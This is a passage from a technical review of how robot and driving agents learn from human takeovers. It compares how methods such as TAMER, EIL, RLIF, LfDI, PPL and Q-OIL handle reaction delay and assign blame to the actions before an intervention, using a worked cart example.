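| 4 m/s | Acts after 1.00 s, at 4.0 m | Acts after 1.00 s, at 4.0 m |
| 9 m/s | Acts after 0.67 s, at 6.0 m | Acts after 0.81 s, at 7.3 m |

A delay in the overseer's hand movement can look like evidence accumulation. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to test several rates or measure that delay separately.

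Tests of this kind exist for ordinary driving. Bontje and colleagues found seven publications that compare accumulation with a fixed threshold on what a person perceives. Five support accumulation, one shows a partial improvement and one supports the threshold. In one of the five, drivers steering towards a bend began to turn at a point that depended on how fast their error was growing, and the comparison allowed for a fixed motor delay. The evidence is weaker than five independent results would be, because two of the five use the same data and one researcher co-wrote both the other three and the review. The review also leaves out studies of takeovers, so applying its results to overseers assumes that people monitor a car much as they drive one.

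The study closest to the takeovers in this model is Nie and colleagues (2026), which applied the drift-diffusion model to drivers who take over on their own initiative at traffic bottlenecks and examined the influence of the automated car's driving strategy and the time to arrival. Bottlenecks suit the model because what the car will do becomes clearer to the driver as time runs out. Many modellers represent this urgency with a bound that falls as the deadline approaches, but in the reviewed traffic studies a falling bound improved the fit only in some cases.

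Accumulation also implies that evidence should build up more slowly when a person looks away. One model of emergency braking fit real crashes and near-crashes better when it gave less weight to the growing image of the car ahead during glances off the road. This agrees with Kamaraj and Lee's simulated drivers, who used the automation more when they paid less attention.

If evidence accumulates, a brief event should also affect the decision, at least if it happens while the person is deciding. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) tested this with 30 people who had to decide whether to overtake. In some trials, the oncoming car slowed for two seconds and then returned to its original speed, which should have added evidence that it was safe to go. The study found no effect on choices or response times, although the paper notes that similar brief changes had affected decisions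 at intersections. An accumulation model still described the decisions well, but the study compared it only with other accumulation models.

### A verdict on a history

If overseers do accumulate evidence, a takeover is a judgment of everything the agent has done since they began to watch, and the last action merely tips the total. Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the value gaps at successive steps. For an overseer who starts at zero with no noise or leak, a takeover decision at step T shows that

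g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T ≥ a, while g₁ + g₂ + … + g_{T−1} < a

The final gap can be tiny, and with noise it can be zero. If the total is 9.9 when the cart returns to the centre, a small random rise will trigger a takeover even though the cart is doing exactly what the overseer wants. An engineer who applies the basic rule will conclude that staying central is worth less than 4, when it is worth 9.

Accumulation also changes what an overseer's silence means. Ten drifts in a row without a takeover show that drifting adds less than a tenth of the bound each time, so a long silence is much stronger evidence of approval than a short one. This was not true under the fixed rule. But just before a takeover, the overseer is silent despite being close to the bound, and a log of single steps can't show this.

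The same history could explain overseers who look inconsistent. In the log with six takeovers in fifty passes, the six are due to chance under graded error. But an accumulating overseer might have taken over on exactly those runs where the cart had already misbehaved earlier in the corridor. An engineer can check this by comparing what the cart did before the six passes with what it did before the other 44. The check requires records of complete runs rather than isolated moments, and an assumption about when the overseer's count resets to zero. Zhong and colleagues avoided the need for a reset assumption by modelling only the first takeover in each drive.

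## Reaction delay between judgment and takeover

Under most of the takeover rules so far, the overseer takes control as soon as their judgment crosses the threshold. A real overseer has to move a hand or foot first, and may choose to wait. The *reaction delay* is the time between the judgment and the takeover. Of these two events, a log records only the takeover.

### Waiting and moving

Suppose the cart makes ten decisions a second and turns towards the wall.

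| Time | Step | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | The cart heads for the wall |
| 0.4 s | 4 | The overseer judges this to be below tolerance, but waits to see if the cart will correct itself |
| 1.1 s | 11 | The overseer gives up waiting and reaches for the joystick |
| 1.3 s | 13 | The cart returns to the centre |
| 1.6 s | 16 | The overseer has control |

The reaction delay is 1.2 seconds, made up of 0.7 seconds of deliberate waiting and 0.5 seconds of movement. The first 0.4 seconds come before the judgment and so aren't part of it. (The non-decision time in evidence accumulation models covers the movement and part of those first 0.4 seconds, but no deliberate waiting.)

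An overseer can spend far longer waiting than moving, as with the robot operator who gave a stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds. The wait also depends on what the agent does in the meantime, so it can prevent a takeover as well as delay one. If the cart had returned to the centre after 1.0 second, the overseer would have left it alone, and there would be no record of their disapproval in the log.

### How a late takeover mislabels the log

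In this log, the basic rule pairs the takeover at step 16 with what the cart was doing then, which was staying central. The rule therefore implies that staying central is worth less than 4. The cart headed for the wall during steps 0 to 12 without a takeover, so the rule also implies that heading for the wall is worth at least 4. Both conclusions are wrong, because staying central is worth 9 and heading for the wall is worth 2. More data won't help if this pattern repeats, because every takeover comes with 13 false approvals.

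If the cart keeps heading for the wall until the overseer has control, the engineer correctly identifies the action the overseer objected to but mistakes the state in which they objected. Suppose the overseer objects once the cart is within a metre of the wall. With a delay of 1.2 seconds, a cart approaching at 0.5 m/s is 0.4 metres away when the overseer takes over, and one approaching at 0.25 m/s is 0.7 metres away. An overseer who reacts slowly therefore looks more tolerant than they are, especially when the agent is fast.

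Late corrections are also worse examples to copy, since they show how to escape from a bad situation rather than how to avoid it. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, and its average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,343 with long ones, given the same amount of data.

### Times measured after an alarm

Most published takeover times come from drivers responding to an alarm. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* measures takeover time from the alarm to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal movement of more than 10%.

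| Source of the cases | Number of cases | Range of mean times | Average of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four vehicle manufacturers | 1,143 | 0.83–3.10 s | 1.14 s |
| Published studies | 520 | 0.69–19.79 s | 2.72 s |

The first row comes from a 2019 study by Favarò et al. and the second from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang et al. The review suggests that times in real cars can differ considerably from those in simulators, where much of the research takes place.

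Delays vary widely around these averages. In one study in the review, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, with a standard deviation in both cases of about a second, or ten steps on the cart. The distributions also have a long tail of slow responses, so an engineer who corrects every log by the average delay will be far off for some takeovers.

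These figures are only a rough guide to the delay in a threshold model. A driver who hears an alarm may have to put down a phone, look up and work out what is wrong. An overseer who has been watching and has already judged the agent's behaviour only needs to act. But the driver knows from the alarm that waiting won't help, whereas an overseer who acts unprompted may wait for the agent to recover.

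Two studies cited in the review found that the time drivers need to get physically ready to take control changes little between situations. Most of the variation in takeover time therefore probably comes from noticing, understanding and deciding. Takeover time also depends on urgency, so it doesn't simply measure how fast drivers can respond.

### Drivers who take over unprompted

When an overseer takes control without an alarm, nobody knows when the reaction delay began. If a car is gradually closing on the one ahead, one driver may become concerned after one second and another after five, and neither gives any sign until they act.

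Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance that a person must supervise. They analysed 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. They excluded takeovers made to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, since these are weak evidence of how well the car was driving.

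Even the end of the delay is slightly unclear. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to do so before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, less than one of the cart's steps, so an engineer can use either moment as the end of the delay without much harm. The judgment, though, might have come several seconds earlier.

One figure in the study is easy to mistake for a reaction time. When drivers braked, the average time to collision, which is the time until impact if neither car changes speed, reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou explain that this reflects the driver's developing response, the car's dynamics and the movement of the car ahead. (The 1.2-second delay in the cart example is unrelated.)

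The same pattern affects how an engineer should label the steps after a takeover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The most dangerous moment therefore often comes when the human is already driving, and an engineer who blames whoever is in control at that moment will blame the human.

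Wang and Zhou also looked for signs that a takeover was coming. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate how a human would have driven in each second before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing the gap faster than the simulated human would have. This difference suggests roughly when a driver might start to object, but it only slightly improved predictions of takeovers.

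Another way to estimate the delay is to compare takeovers at different speeds. In the earlier example, the overseer took control 0.3 metres closer to the wall when the cart was 0.25 m/s faster, and 0.3 divided by 0.25 gives the delay of 1.2 seconds. This assumes that speed doesn't change the delay and that the overseer has a fixed threshold instead of accumulating evidence.

### TAMER's delay density

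An engineer who doesn't know the exact delay can spread the blame over several earlier steps, according to how likely each was to have prompted the overseer. Knox and Stone (2009) did this in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these signals and picks the action it predicts will get the most approval.

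TAMER assumes that each signal refers to a single earlier step. It has a probability density f over the possible delays, and the credit for a step that began x seconds before the signal and ended y seconds before it is

credit = ∫ f(u) du, from u = y to u = x

Each step's credit is the probability that the person meant that step, so the credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone set f to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, since nobody responds that fast.

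In Knox and Stone's *Mountain Car* experiment, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to get up a hill. It acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. They treated all reaction delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely, so the probability density in that range is 1/0.4, or 2.5 per second. Suppose the cart works at the same rate and the overseer signals disapproval, worth −1. All scores start at 0, and the step size for learning is 1.

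| Time before the signal | Cart's action | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s | Stay central | 0 s | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s | Drift near the wall | 0.10 s | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | Head for the wall | 0.15 s | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 s | Head for the wall | 0.15 s | 0.375 | −0.375 |

Heading for the wall loses 0.75 in total, drifting loses 0.25 and staying central loses nothing. A method that penalized only the latest action would have subtracted the full 1 from staying central.

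If the same sequence comes before every signal, the scores settle at −1.2 for heading for the wall and −0.4 for drifting. Drifting still gets a third as much blame as heading for the wall, however often the sequence repeats. TAMER can learn that drifting is harmless only if the cart sometimes drifts without heading for the wall first.

In *Mountain Car*, agents trained by 19 people did better on average over 20 attempts than agents that learned from the game's own score. This supports TAMER as a whole, but the experiment had no version without the delay density, so it doesn't show how much the density helped.

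Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, propose a more realistic density, a gamma distribution that rises quickly and has a long tail. They chose its shape to match how long people took to search a display and press a button, and gave no credit to delays under 0.3 seconds. If the curve starts at 0.3 seconds, its average delay is 0.86 seconds. It would still fit the overseer in the cart example badly. If the overseer took over 1.2 seconds after the judgment, the curve would put 83% of the blame on steps after the judgment. They expect delays to differ between people and tasks, and suggest calibrating the curve for each person with a short search task. That would measure how fast someone responds but not how long they choose to wait.

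People also respond to what they think an agent is about to do. Knox and colleagues give the example of an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog that is staring at a cupcake, because the owner expects the dog to eat it and doesn't mind the staring itself. An overseer who takes over because of a forecast, as in MILE, similarly acts before the action they object to, so a density that covers only earlier steps will attribute the takeover to actions the overseer didn't object to.

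A threshold model also needs a rule for when the overseer gives no signal. TAMER learns nothing at those times, because the person may not be paying attention. EIL and MILE treat the lack of a takeover as approval, so they need to correct for reaction delay in two ways. They have to assign the blame for a takeover to earlier steps, and they have to wait until the overseer has had time to react before counting a step as approved.

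### Backtracking and sub-goals

Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, build the delay into the takeover rule. Their overseer takes over when the probability of serious damage was too high k\* steps ago. In terms of value, the rule is

take over at step t if Q(s, a) at step t − k\* was below τ

Bi and colleagues treat k\* as unknown and never estimate it. They use two methods to make the agent's training less sensitive to it.

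*Backtracking* rewrites the agent's actions from just before the takeover. It assumes that the agent's action M steps before the takeover was still acceptable, and fills in the steps between that action and the overseer's first correction. The example below uses M = 4 and linear interpolation, with steering from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right).

| Steps before the takeover | What happened | What the agent learns to do |
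|---|---|---|
| 4 | Agent steers 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Agent steers 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | Agent steers 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 1 | Agent steers 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 0 | Overseer steers −0.8 | −0.8 |

The agent thus learns to start correcting three steps earlier than the overseer did. The intermediate actions are guesses, since nobody steered that way, and Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a heuristic.

The second method divides the policy into two levels. The upper level picks a *sub-goal*, a compact description of the situation the car should be in k steps later, and the lower level picks an action to get there. In training, the sub-goal is the situation the car reached k steps later. If the car leaves its lane and the overseer reacts late, the actions during the delay are bad examples. But a few seconds later the car is back in its lane, roughly where it would have been if the overseer had reacted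 promptly, so the sub-goal can still be a good example.

This works only if k is long enough for the car to have recovered, but a distant sub-goal makes it harder for the lower level to choose the current action. Bi and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps in a driving simulator that ran at four steps a second, and five steps (1.25 seconds) worked best.

Bi and colleagues started each agent with 30 minutes of recorded driving, then let it drive for 15 minutes in each round and measured how long and how far it went between takeovers. Backtracking and sub-goals each improved on the simpler alternatives, and the combination did best and needed the least new data per round. An agent trained to imitate all the data without either method improved for a few rounds and then levelled off. They also tested backtracking without sub-goals on a one-tenth-scale truck driving among pedestrians. The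 truck needed fewer corrections over time, but they did not compare backtracking with another method there.

The experiments don't establish that the improvement came from correcting the delay, because Bi and colleagues didn't measure or vary it. Backtracking also gives the agent more data, with an average of 23 images per takeover without sub-goals, compared with 17 when the agent learned only from the overseer's driving. Sub-goals make the agent plan ahead, which could help even if the overseer reacted instantly. If a driver needs about 1.14 seconds to respond, as in the manufacturers' data, a sub-goal 1.25 seconds away leaves almost no time for the car to recover.

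### When the delay varies

The average delay can be misleading when an overseer's attention varies. Suppose an overseer responds in 0.6 seconds nine times out of ten, but takes 6.6 seconds the other time because they are looking elsewhere. The average is 1.2 seconds, but no takeover has a delay close to that. A density with two peaks would fit, but the engineer would have to know about both peaks. Backtracking goes wrong when the delay exceeds M steps. If the agent in the steering example was already steering 0.3 four steps before the takeover, backtracking treats that mistake as acceptable and starts the correction from it.

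*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reaction delay continuously instead of treating it as fixed. Its model predicts how well a driver will control the car in the first seconds after taking over. It uses the driver's steering and pedal use to update its estimates of the delay between deciding and acting, perceptual error, and sensitivity to approaching objects. In a study with 41 people, these estimates correlated with eye-tracking measures. The method is hard to apply before a takeover, when the overseer isn't steering, but an eye tracker could at least show when they looked away.

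An engineer could also estimate the delay from the log by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts the takeovers. This fails when neighbouring steps are too similar. If the cart always heads for the wall for two seconds before a takeover, delays of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds pair every takeover with the same action and fit almost equally well. Brief faults that start at known times would distinguish these delays, and are easy to introduce in a simulator.

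Delays may also grow during training. Zhu and colleagues expect overseers to wait longer as they come to trust the agent to recover from small mistakes. If the delay rises from 0.5 to 2 seconds, a correction calibrated at the start will later attribute takeovers to the wrong steps. The time between takeovers, which Bi and colleagues used to measure progress, would also increase even if the agent drove no better, because some mistakes that once led to a takeover would now pass without one. Testing the agent with an overseer new to it, or with a program that has a fixed tolerance, could show whether the improvement is real.

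All these corrections assume that the overseer objected to something at a particular moment. But overseers may respond to a stretch of stalled progress, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, or to a robot arm's preceding path as well as its current state, as Wang and colleagues conclude. In that case, even an engineer who knew the exact delay could not trace the takeover to a single action.

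## Assigning blame to the actions before a takeover

An engineer who can't trace a takeover to one action still has to decide what the agent should learn from the actions before it. Published methods for this differ widely and are easiest to compare on a single log.

Suppose the cart's overseer is only half watching and takes over when the value gaps of the last ten steps add up to more than 25.

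| Step | Cart's action | Value gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay central | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Drift | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Stay central | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | Stay central | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Head for the wall | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | Head for the wall | 7 | 17 |
| 7 | Head for the wall | 7 | 24 |
| 8 | Steer back to the centre | 0 | 24 |
| 9 | Stay central | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | Drift | 3 | 27 |

The overseer takes over after step 10, just as the cart is about to drift again, and steers it to the centre. An attentive overseer with a tolerance of 4 would have taken over at step 5. The actions at steps 5 to 7 are therefore to blame. Steering back at step 8 was correct, and the drift at step 10 would have been tolerable on its own.

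### Fixed windows

EIL marks a stretch of steps before a takeover as bad. This *blame window* was 15 steps long in the car experiments. A window of that length covers all ten steps of the cart's log, so EIL wrongly marks seven of them as bad.

Spencer and colleagues chose 15 steps because their car planned 15 steps ahead. A path that the car picked 15 steps before a takeover would have ended roughly where the takeover happened, so it is reasonable to blame that choice for the takeover. They gave less weight to the driver's reaction time, which is usually much shorter than the planning horizon.

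Other data can outweigh some of the wrong labels. The cart stays central in many stretches without a takeover, so a few wrong labels for staying central do little harm. Wrong labels are a bigger problem for steering back, because the cart does it only after heading for the wall, and a takeover often follows.

According to Spencer and colleagues, a badly chosen window only makes EIL perform more like HG-DAgger. Zhu and colleagues got worse results with slow overseers. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did marking everything outside the five-step window as good, which on the log above would count the first move towards the wall as good driving. They settled on treating only steps outside the 30-step window as good, but EIL's results on the highway were still poor.

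*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) still uses a fixed window. It marks a set number of steps before each takeover as undesirable when it retrains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

An engineer can also ignore the steps in the window instead of penalising them. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) do this in *Robot Learning on the Job* with Sirius, a system that trains a robot arm by imitation and weights each sample. Their window is also 15 steps, but for a different reason. Their operator took about two seconds to react, and the robot made about 15 movements in that time.

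The weight of a sample is the share its category should have in training divided by the share it has in the data. The overseer's corrections should make up half of training, the steps before takeovers none of it, and the original demonstrations the same share as in the data. With made-up shares for the data, this gives:

| Kind of sample | Share of data | Share of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
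| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Overseer's corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Last 15 steps before a takeover | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Other agent actions | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

All ten steps in the cart's log get a weight of 0, which removes them from the training data. The harmless steps among them aren't penalised, but the cart also doesn't learn to avoid the wall. It only stops copying its own moves towards the wall. If the overseer had taken another 15 steps to react, those moves would have counted as ordinary driving, and the cart would have copied them.

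When Liu and colleagues tested the zero weight by treating the steps before takeovers like any other agent actions, the robot's success rate fell on both simulated tasks. They also tried reinforcement learning on the same data, with a reward of −0.25 for steps before a takeover, 0.25 for corrections and 1 for success, and it did significantly worse than weighted copying. They think values are hard to learn from such data because the overseer's rescues make every recorded attempt end in success. Only one person supervised each task, so a window based on that person's reactions might not suit anyone else.

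### A penalty carried back by value learning

Value learning can spread blame without a window. In RLIF, the reinforcement learning method of Luo and colleagues, the agent's last action before a takeover earns −1 and every other action earns 0. Because an action's value includes discounted later rewards, the penalty also lowers the values of earlier actions. If the cart always repeats the ten steps and the discount factor is 0.9, an action k steps before the last one is worth

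Q = −0.9ᵏ

Blame shrinks with distance from the takeover. The final drift is worth −1, step 9 is worth −0.9 and steering back is worth −0.81. The three moves towards the wall are worth −0.73, −0.66 and −0.59, and step 1 is still worth −0.39. This suits an overseer who takes over promptly, but this one acted late, so steering back from the wall gets more blame than heading for it.

These values change as the cart finds better actions, because the value of each action depends on what the cart will do next. If the cart learns that staying central at step 5 avoids a takeover, the actions at steps 1 to 4 lose their penalty, which they would keep under a fixed window.

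The same process can remove blame from the wrong steps. If the cart stays central at step 10, the total remains at 24 and the overseer doesn't take over. Once the cart has learned this, the value of every earlier step rises to 0, including the moves towards the wall. Value learning therefore tends to blame the last step at which the agent could still have avoided the takeover, and if the overseer adds up faults, that step may be a trivial one.

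### Learning from Delayed Interventions

Zhu and colleagues designed Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) for overseers like this one. They assume that the overseer adds up the agent's errors over the last w steps and takes over when the sum exceeds a limit α. A more distracted overseer has a higher limit but still reacts at once to a single error larger than α. In the cart's log, w is 10, α is 25 and the errors are the value gaps.

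LfDI doesn't label individual steps. It compares whole stretches, using an inequality that follows from the takeover rule. Let C be the total error of a stretch. Suppose stretch i led to a takeover when the limit was αᵢ, and stretch j stayed quiet when the limit was αⱼ. Then

C(i) > αᵢ and C(j) ≤ αⱼ

If αⱼ is no higher than αᵢ, these combine into

C(i) > αᵢ ≥ αⱼ ≥ C(j)

so stretch i must have contained more error. If the quiet stretch had a higher limit, nothing follows. The cart's ten steps total 27, and a quiet stretch under a limit of 40 could total 35.

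LfDI learns an error score c(s, a) that agrees with as many of these comparisons as possible. Let Ĉ be the sum of the learned scores over a stretch. The probability that i contains more error than j is

P = exp(Ĉ(i)) / (exp(Ĉ(i)) + exp(Ĉ(j)))

and the comparison loss is −ln P. For example, take a quiet stretch under a limit of 10 in which the cart stayed central seven times and drifted three times. All scores start at 0, so P is 0.5. A gradient step changes the score of each action in proportion to how much more often it occurs in the stretch that led to the takeover. With a step size of 0.1:

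| Action | Times before the takeover | Times in the quiet stretch | Change in error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay central | 4 | 7 | −0.15 |
| Drift | 2 | 3 | −0.05 |
| Head for the wall | 3 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Steer back | 1 | 0 | +0.05 |

Heading for the wall gets most of the blame, although it happened several steps before the takeover. Drifting gets none, since the overseer tolerated more of it elsewhere. Steering back gets a third as much blame as heading for the wall because it doesn't appear in the quiet stretch. A quiet stretch in which the cart turned towards the wall once and steered back would help to reduce the blame on steering back.

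Comparisons alone leave the scores poorly determined. Adding 5 to the score of every action adds the same amount to both stretches, so P doesn't change. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second loss. They take an action a\* by the overseer, add random noise ε, and train the score to equal the size of the noise:

(c(s, a\* + ε) − ‖ε‖)²

This sets the score of the overseer's own actions to about zero and makes the score rise with distance from them. It can also clear steering back if the overseer has ever done the same thing in a similar position. Finally, LfDI trains the policy by minimising

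c(s, π(s))² in all states + ‖π(s) − a\*‖² in states where the overseer had control

plus a penalty on large weights. The first term lets the agent learn in states where nobody showed it what to do.

One competing method learned from direct questions about which of two stretches was better. It used at least as many questions as LfDI had takeovers.

| Task and measure | LfDI | HG-DAgger | Direct comparisons |
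|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: distance | 928 | 510 | 513 |
| Highway: runs ending in failure | 34% | 85% | 83% |
| Roundabout: completed | 72% | 61% | 65% |
| Roundabout: runs ending in failure | 24% | 36% | 32% |
| Intersection: completed | 51% | 52% | 51% |
| Intersection: runs ending in failure | 40% | 45% | 46% |
| Humanoid: reward | 3,863 | 3,344 | 3,739 |

The highway result is by far the strongest, and the highway experiment had the most data, over 2,200 takeovers. At the intersection, other cars often crashed and blocked the road, which limited how often any method could finish.

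Zhu and colleagues also changed parts of LfDI and tested each version on the highway:

| Version | Distance | Runs ending in failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 928 | 34% |
| Average of five error scores | 970 | 28% |
| Without extra unsupervised driving | 833 | 50% |
| With assigned instead of reported limits | 706 | 58% |
| Without the noise loss | 381 | 99% |

The noise loss is necessary, which suggests that takeover comparisons can usefully supplement the overseer's demonstrations but not replace them. The noise loss without comparisons also had a high failure rate, 84%.

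### Can overseers report their own limit?

Using the inequality requires knowing how lenient the overseer was in each stretch. Zhu and colleagues gave the overseer a target level of leniency at the start of each run, then asked after each takeover for the actual level on a scale from 1 to 4. A 1 means the agent made a minor mistake, and a 2 means it made a serious one, such as an error that would cause a crash within ten steps. A 3 means the run would end without immediate help, and a 4 means it was already too late. Zhu and colleagues argue that people usually know in hindsight how late they took over and that four levels are easy to use.

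The scale describes how bad the situation had become, which isn't quite the same as how much error the overseer was willing to accept. Each answer is in effect a severity rating, which HG-DAgger and EIL don't receive, so some of LfDI's advantage may come from this extra information rather than from its treatment of delay. The version with assigned limits still failed much less often than HG-DAgger, so the ratings can't explain all of the advantage. But even in that version, an experimenter tells the overseer how lenient to be, and an ordinary safety driver has no such target.

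Stretches without a takeover are a bigger problem. If overseers report their limit only after a takeover, the limit for these stretches has to come from a nearby takeover or from the target. Suppose the overseer reads a message while the cart heads for the wall and recovers five times, for a total error of 35. At the next takeover, they are alert again and report a low limit. LfDI will then estimate less error for the message-reading stretch than for the ten-step stretch, which totalled only 27. Overseers also can't report a lapse they never noticed.

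The takeover rule also leaves out the time it takes to reach for the joystick. If errors are never negative, the total can cross the limit only on a step that adds to it, so the rule doesn't allow a takeover after the cart has recovered. A delay affects the comparisons less. If the overseer in the example needed two more steps to take control while the cart stayed central, a ten-step window would still contain all three moves towards the wall.

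### Rejecting actions the agent never carried out

Another approach is to leave the past alone and blame what the agent was about to do. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), in which the overseer watches a forecast of the agent's path, works this way. After a takeover, Cai and colleagues compare the overseer's action a_h with the agent's proposed action a_n, using the loss

ln(1 + exp(−β [ln π(a_h | s) − ln π(a_n | s)]))

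where β sets how strongly the comparison counts. PPL uses the same pair of actions in the current state and in the first L predicted states.

On the cart, with L = 4, the takeover produces five comparisons, all favouring steering to the centre over drifting. The moves towards the wall receive no blame because they happened before the takeover. PPL relies on an overseer who watches the forecast and would have taken over at step 5.

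The predicted states also cause a labelling error of their own. A gentle turn might be the right correction a metre from the wall but far too weak at 20 centimetres, and PPL recommends it in both places. Cai and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall compared with the overseer is at most of the order of

√(training error + error in the reused corrections) + mismatch in states

where the last term measures how much the states in the comparisons differ from those the agent visits. A larger L reduces the mismatch but makes the reused corrections less accurate. In simulated driving, L = 4 worked best.

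With human overseers, the PPL agent succeeded in 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, compared with 46% for the next best method and 1% for EIL. The overseers had control for 29% of the training steps with PPL and 69% with EIL. When a program replaced the human, PPL succeeded in 81% of test drives, but only 42% if it just copied the corrections. Copying the reused corrections in the predicted states, without the rejected actions, gave 36%. In those states, the corrections are apparently good enough to show which of two actions is better, but not to imitate. All of these tests were in simulation.

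*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2026) applies this approach to real robot arms with a method called PHIL. The overseer wears a headset that shows the arm's planned path in the room. After a takeover, the policy keeps making plans that the arm doesn't carry out. PHIL treats each of these plans as rejected and the movements the arm made from the same starting position as preferred. It therefore doesn't have to reuse a correction in a state the arm never reached.

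Each plan covers 30 movements, and a new one appears every ten. Suppose the overseer controls the cart from step 11 to step 35, with new plans at steps 11, 21 and 31. The overseer lets go while the last plan is on display, so PHIL counts that plan as accepted and leaves it out. It counts the other two as rejected. For the plan that appears at step 21, the preferred movements are those from step 21 to step 50, and the cart itself chose the last 15.

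PHIL treats an overseer's keeping control as disapproval, much as EIL treats a lack of intervention as approval. Both assumptions fail when the overseer is slow to take or return control. If the plan at step 21 was already fine but the overseer kept control to finish the turn, PHIL trains the cart to avoid a good plan.

With five correction episodes per condition, PHIL raised the average success rate from HG-DAgger's 44.0% to 70.3% for one type of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another. But PHIL's overseers had the headset preview and HG-DAgger's didn't. Jiang and colleagues separated the two factors on four tasks, with 25 test runs for each result:

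| Training method and corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, without preview | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| HG-DAgger, with preview | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| HG-DAgger, mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| PHIL, without preview | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| PHIL, with preview | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| PHIL, mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

Rejecting plans helped only when the overseer had seen them in advance. HG-DAgger with mixed corrections averaged 52%, almost as good as PHIL's best average of 54%. PHIL did worse with mixed corrections than with either kind alone, for no obvious reason, so the method seems fragile. The preview still had a clear benefit for both methods, since robots trained on early corrections made far fewer unnecessary recovery movements.

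### How a reward for corrections can credit the failure

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections are often poor, so their method, Q-OIL, treats them as suggestions. It adds a bonus b to the task reward for each step under the overseer's control, which encourages the agent to try similar actions.

Value learning passes a bonus back to earlier actions, just as it does a penalty. Suppose b is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the overseer steers the cart for ten steps. Once the cart has learned to choose the same ten actions, the bonuses are worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹), or 3.26, at the first step of the correction. They add 2.93 to the value of the final drift and between 1.73 and 2.14 to the value of each move towards the wall. If a successful delivery earns a reward of 1, the actions that lead to a correction will have a higher learned value than delivering the load.

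Q-OIL avoids this with two critics, which are networks that learn action values:

Q_task(s, a) = r + γ E[Q_task(s′, a′)]

Q_opt(s, a) = r + bonus + γ E[Q_task(s′, a′)]

The policy follows the optimistic critic, Q_opt, and also copies corrections to a small extent. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next state from the task critic, whose values include no bonus. The bonus therefore adds 0.5 to the value of each correction step and nothing to the value of the steps before the takeover.

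The bonus also shrinks as the agent improves. If the overseer has made a certain correction ten times and the cart has since made the same move by itself 90 times, the average bonus for that move is only 0.05.

As Teegavarapu and colleagues raised the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation, Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable, but with a single critic the success rate fell. They also trained an agent to cross a 20-by-20 grid. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose towards the goal and the agent reached it.

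Without the bonus, Q-OIL is ordinary reinforcement learning with some copying, so comparing the two shows what the bonus adds. On a two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack pocket in 50% of tests, and the version without the bonus never did. For pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the rates were 70% and 30%, with only ten tests per method.

Rewarding success can also credit the wrong actions. If the cart completes its delivery after the overseer rescues it, a method that credits the whole run will reward the moves towards the wall. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) therefore credits the outcome only to the agent's actions after the overseer has handed back control. This is safe but gives those actions a little too much credit, since the overseer may have left the agent with an easy finish.

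*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) keeps even disapproval out of value learning. It trains a robot hand to predict takeovers and adjusts the policy directly with the predicted probability, so the signal can't mix with the task reward and spread to earlier steps. RLIF depends on that spread. Without it, the cart learns to avoid an action only if a takeover is likely in that state, so the 2026 method needs an overseer who reacts promptly.

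### Wrong blame and wrong excuses

The methods treat the key steps in the cart's log as follows:

| Method | Heading for the wall (steps 5–7) | Steering back (step 8) | Drifting (step 10) |
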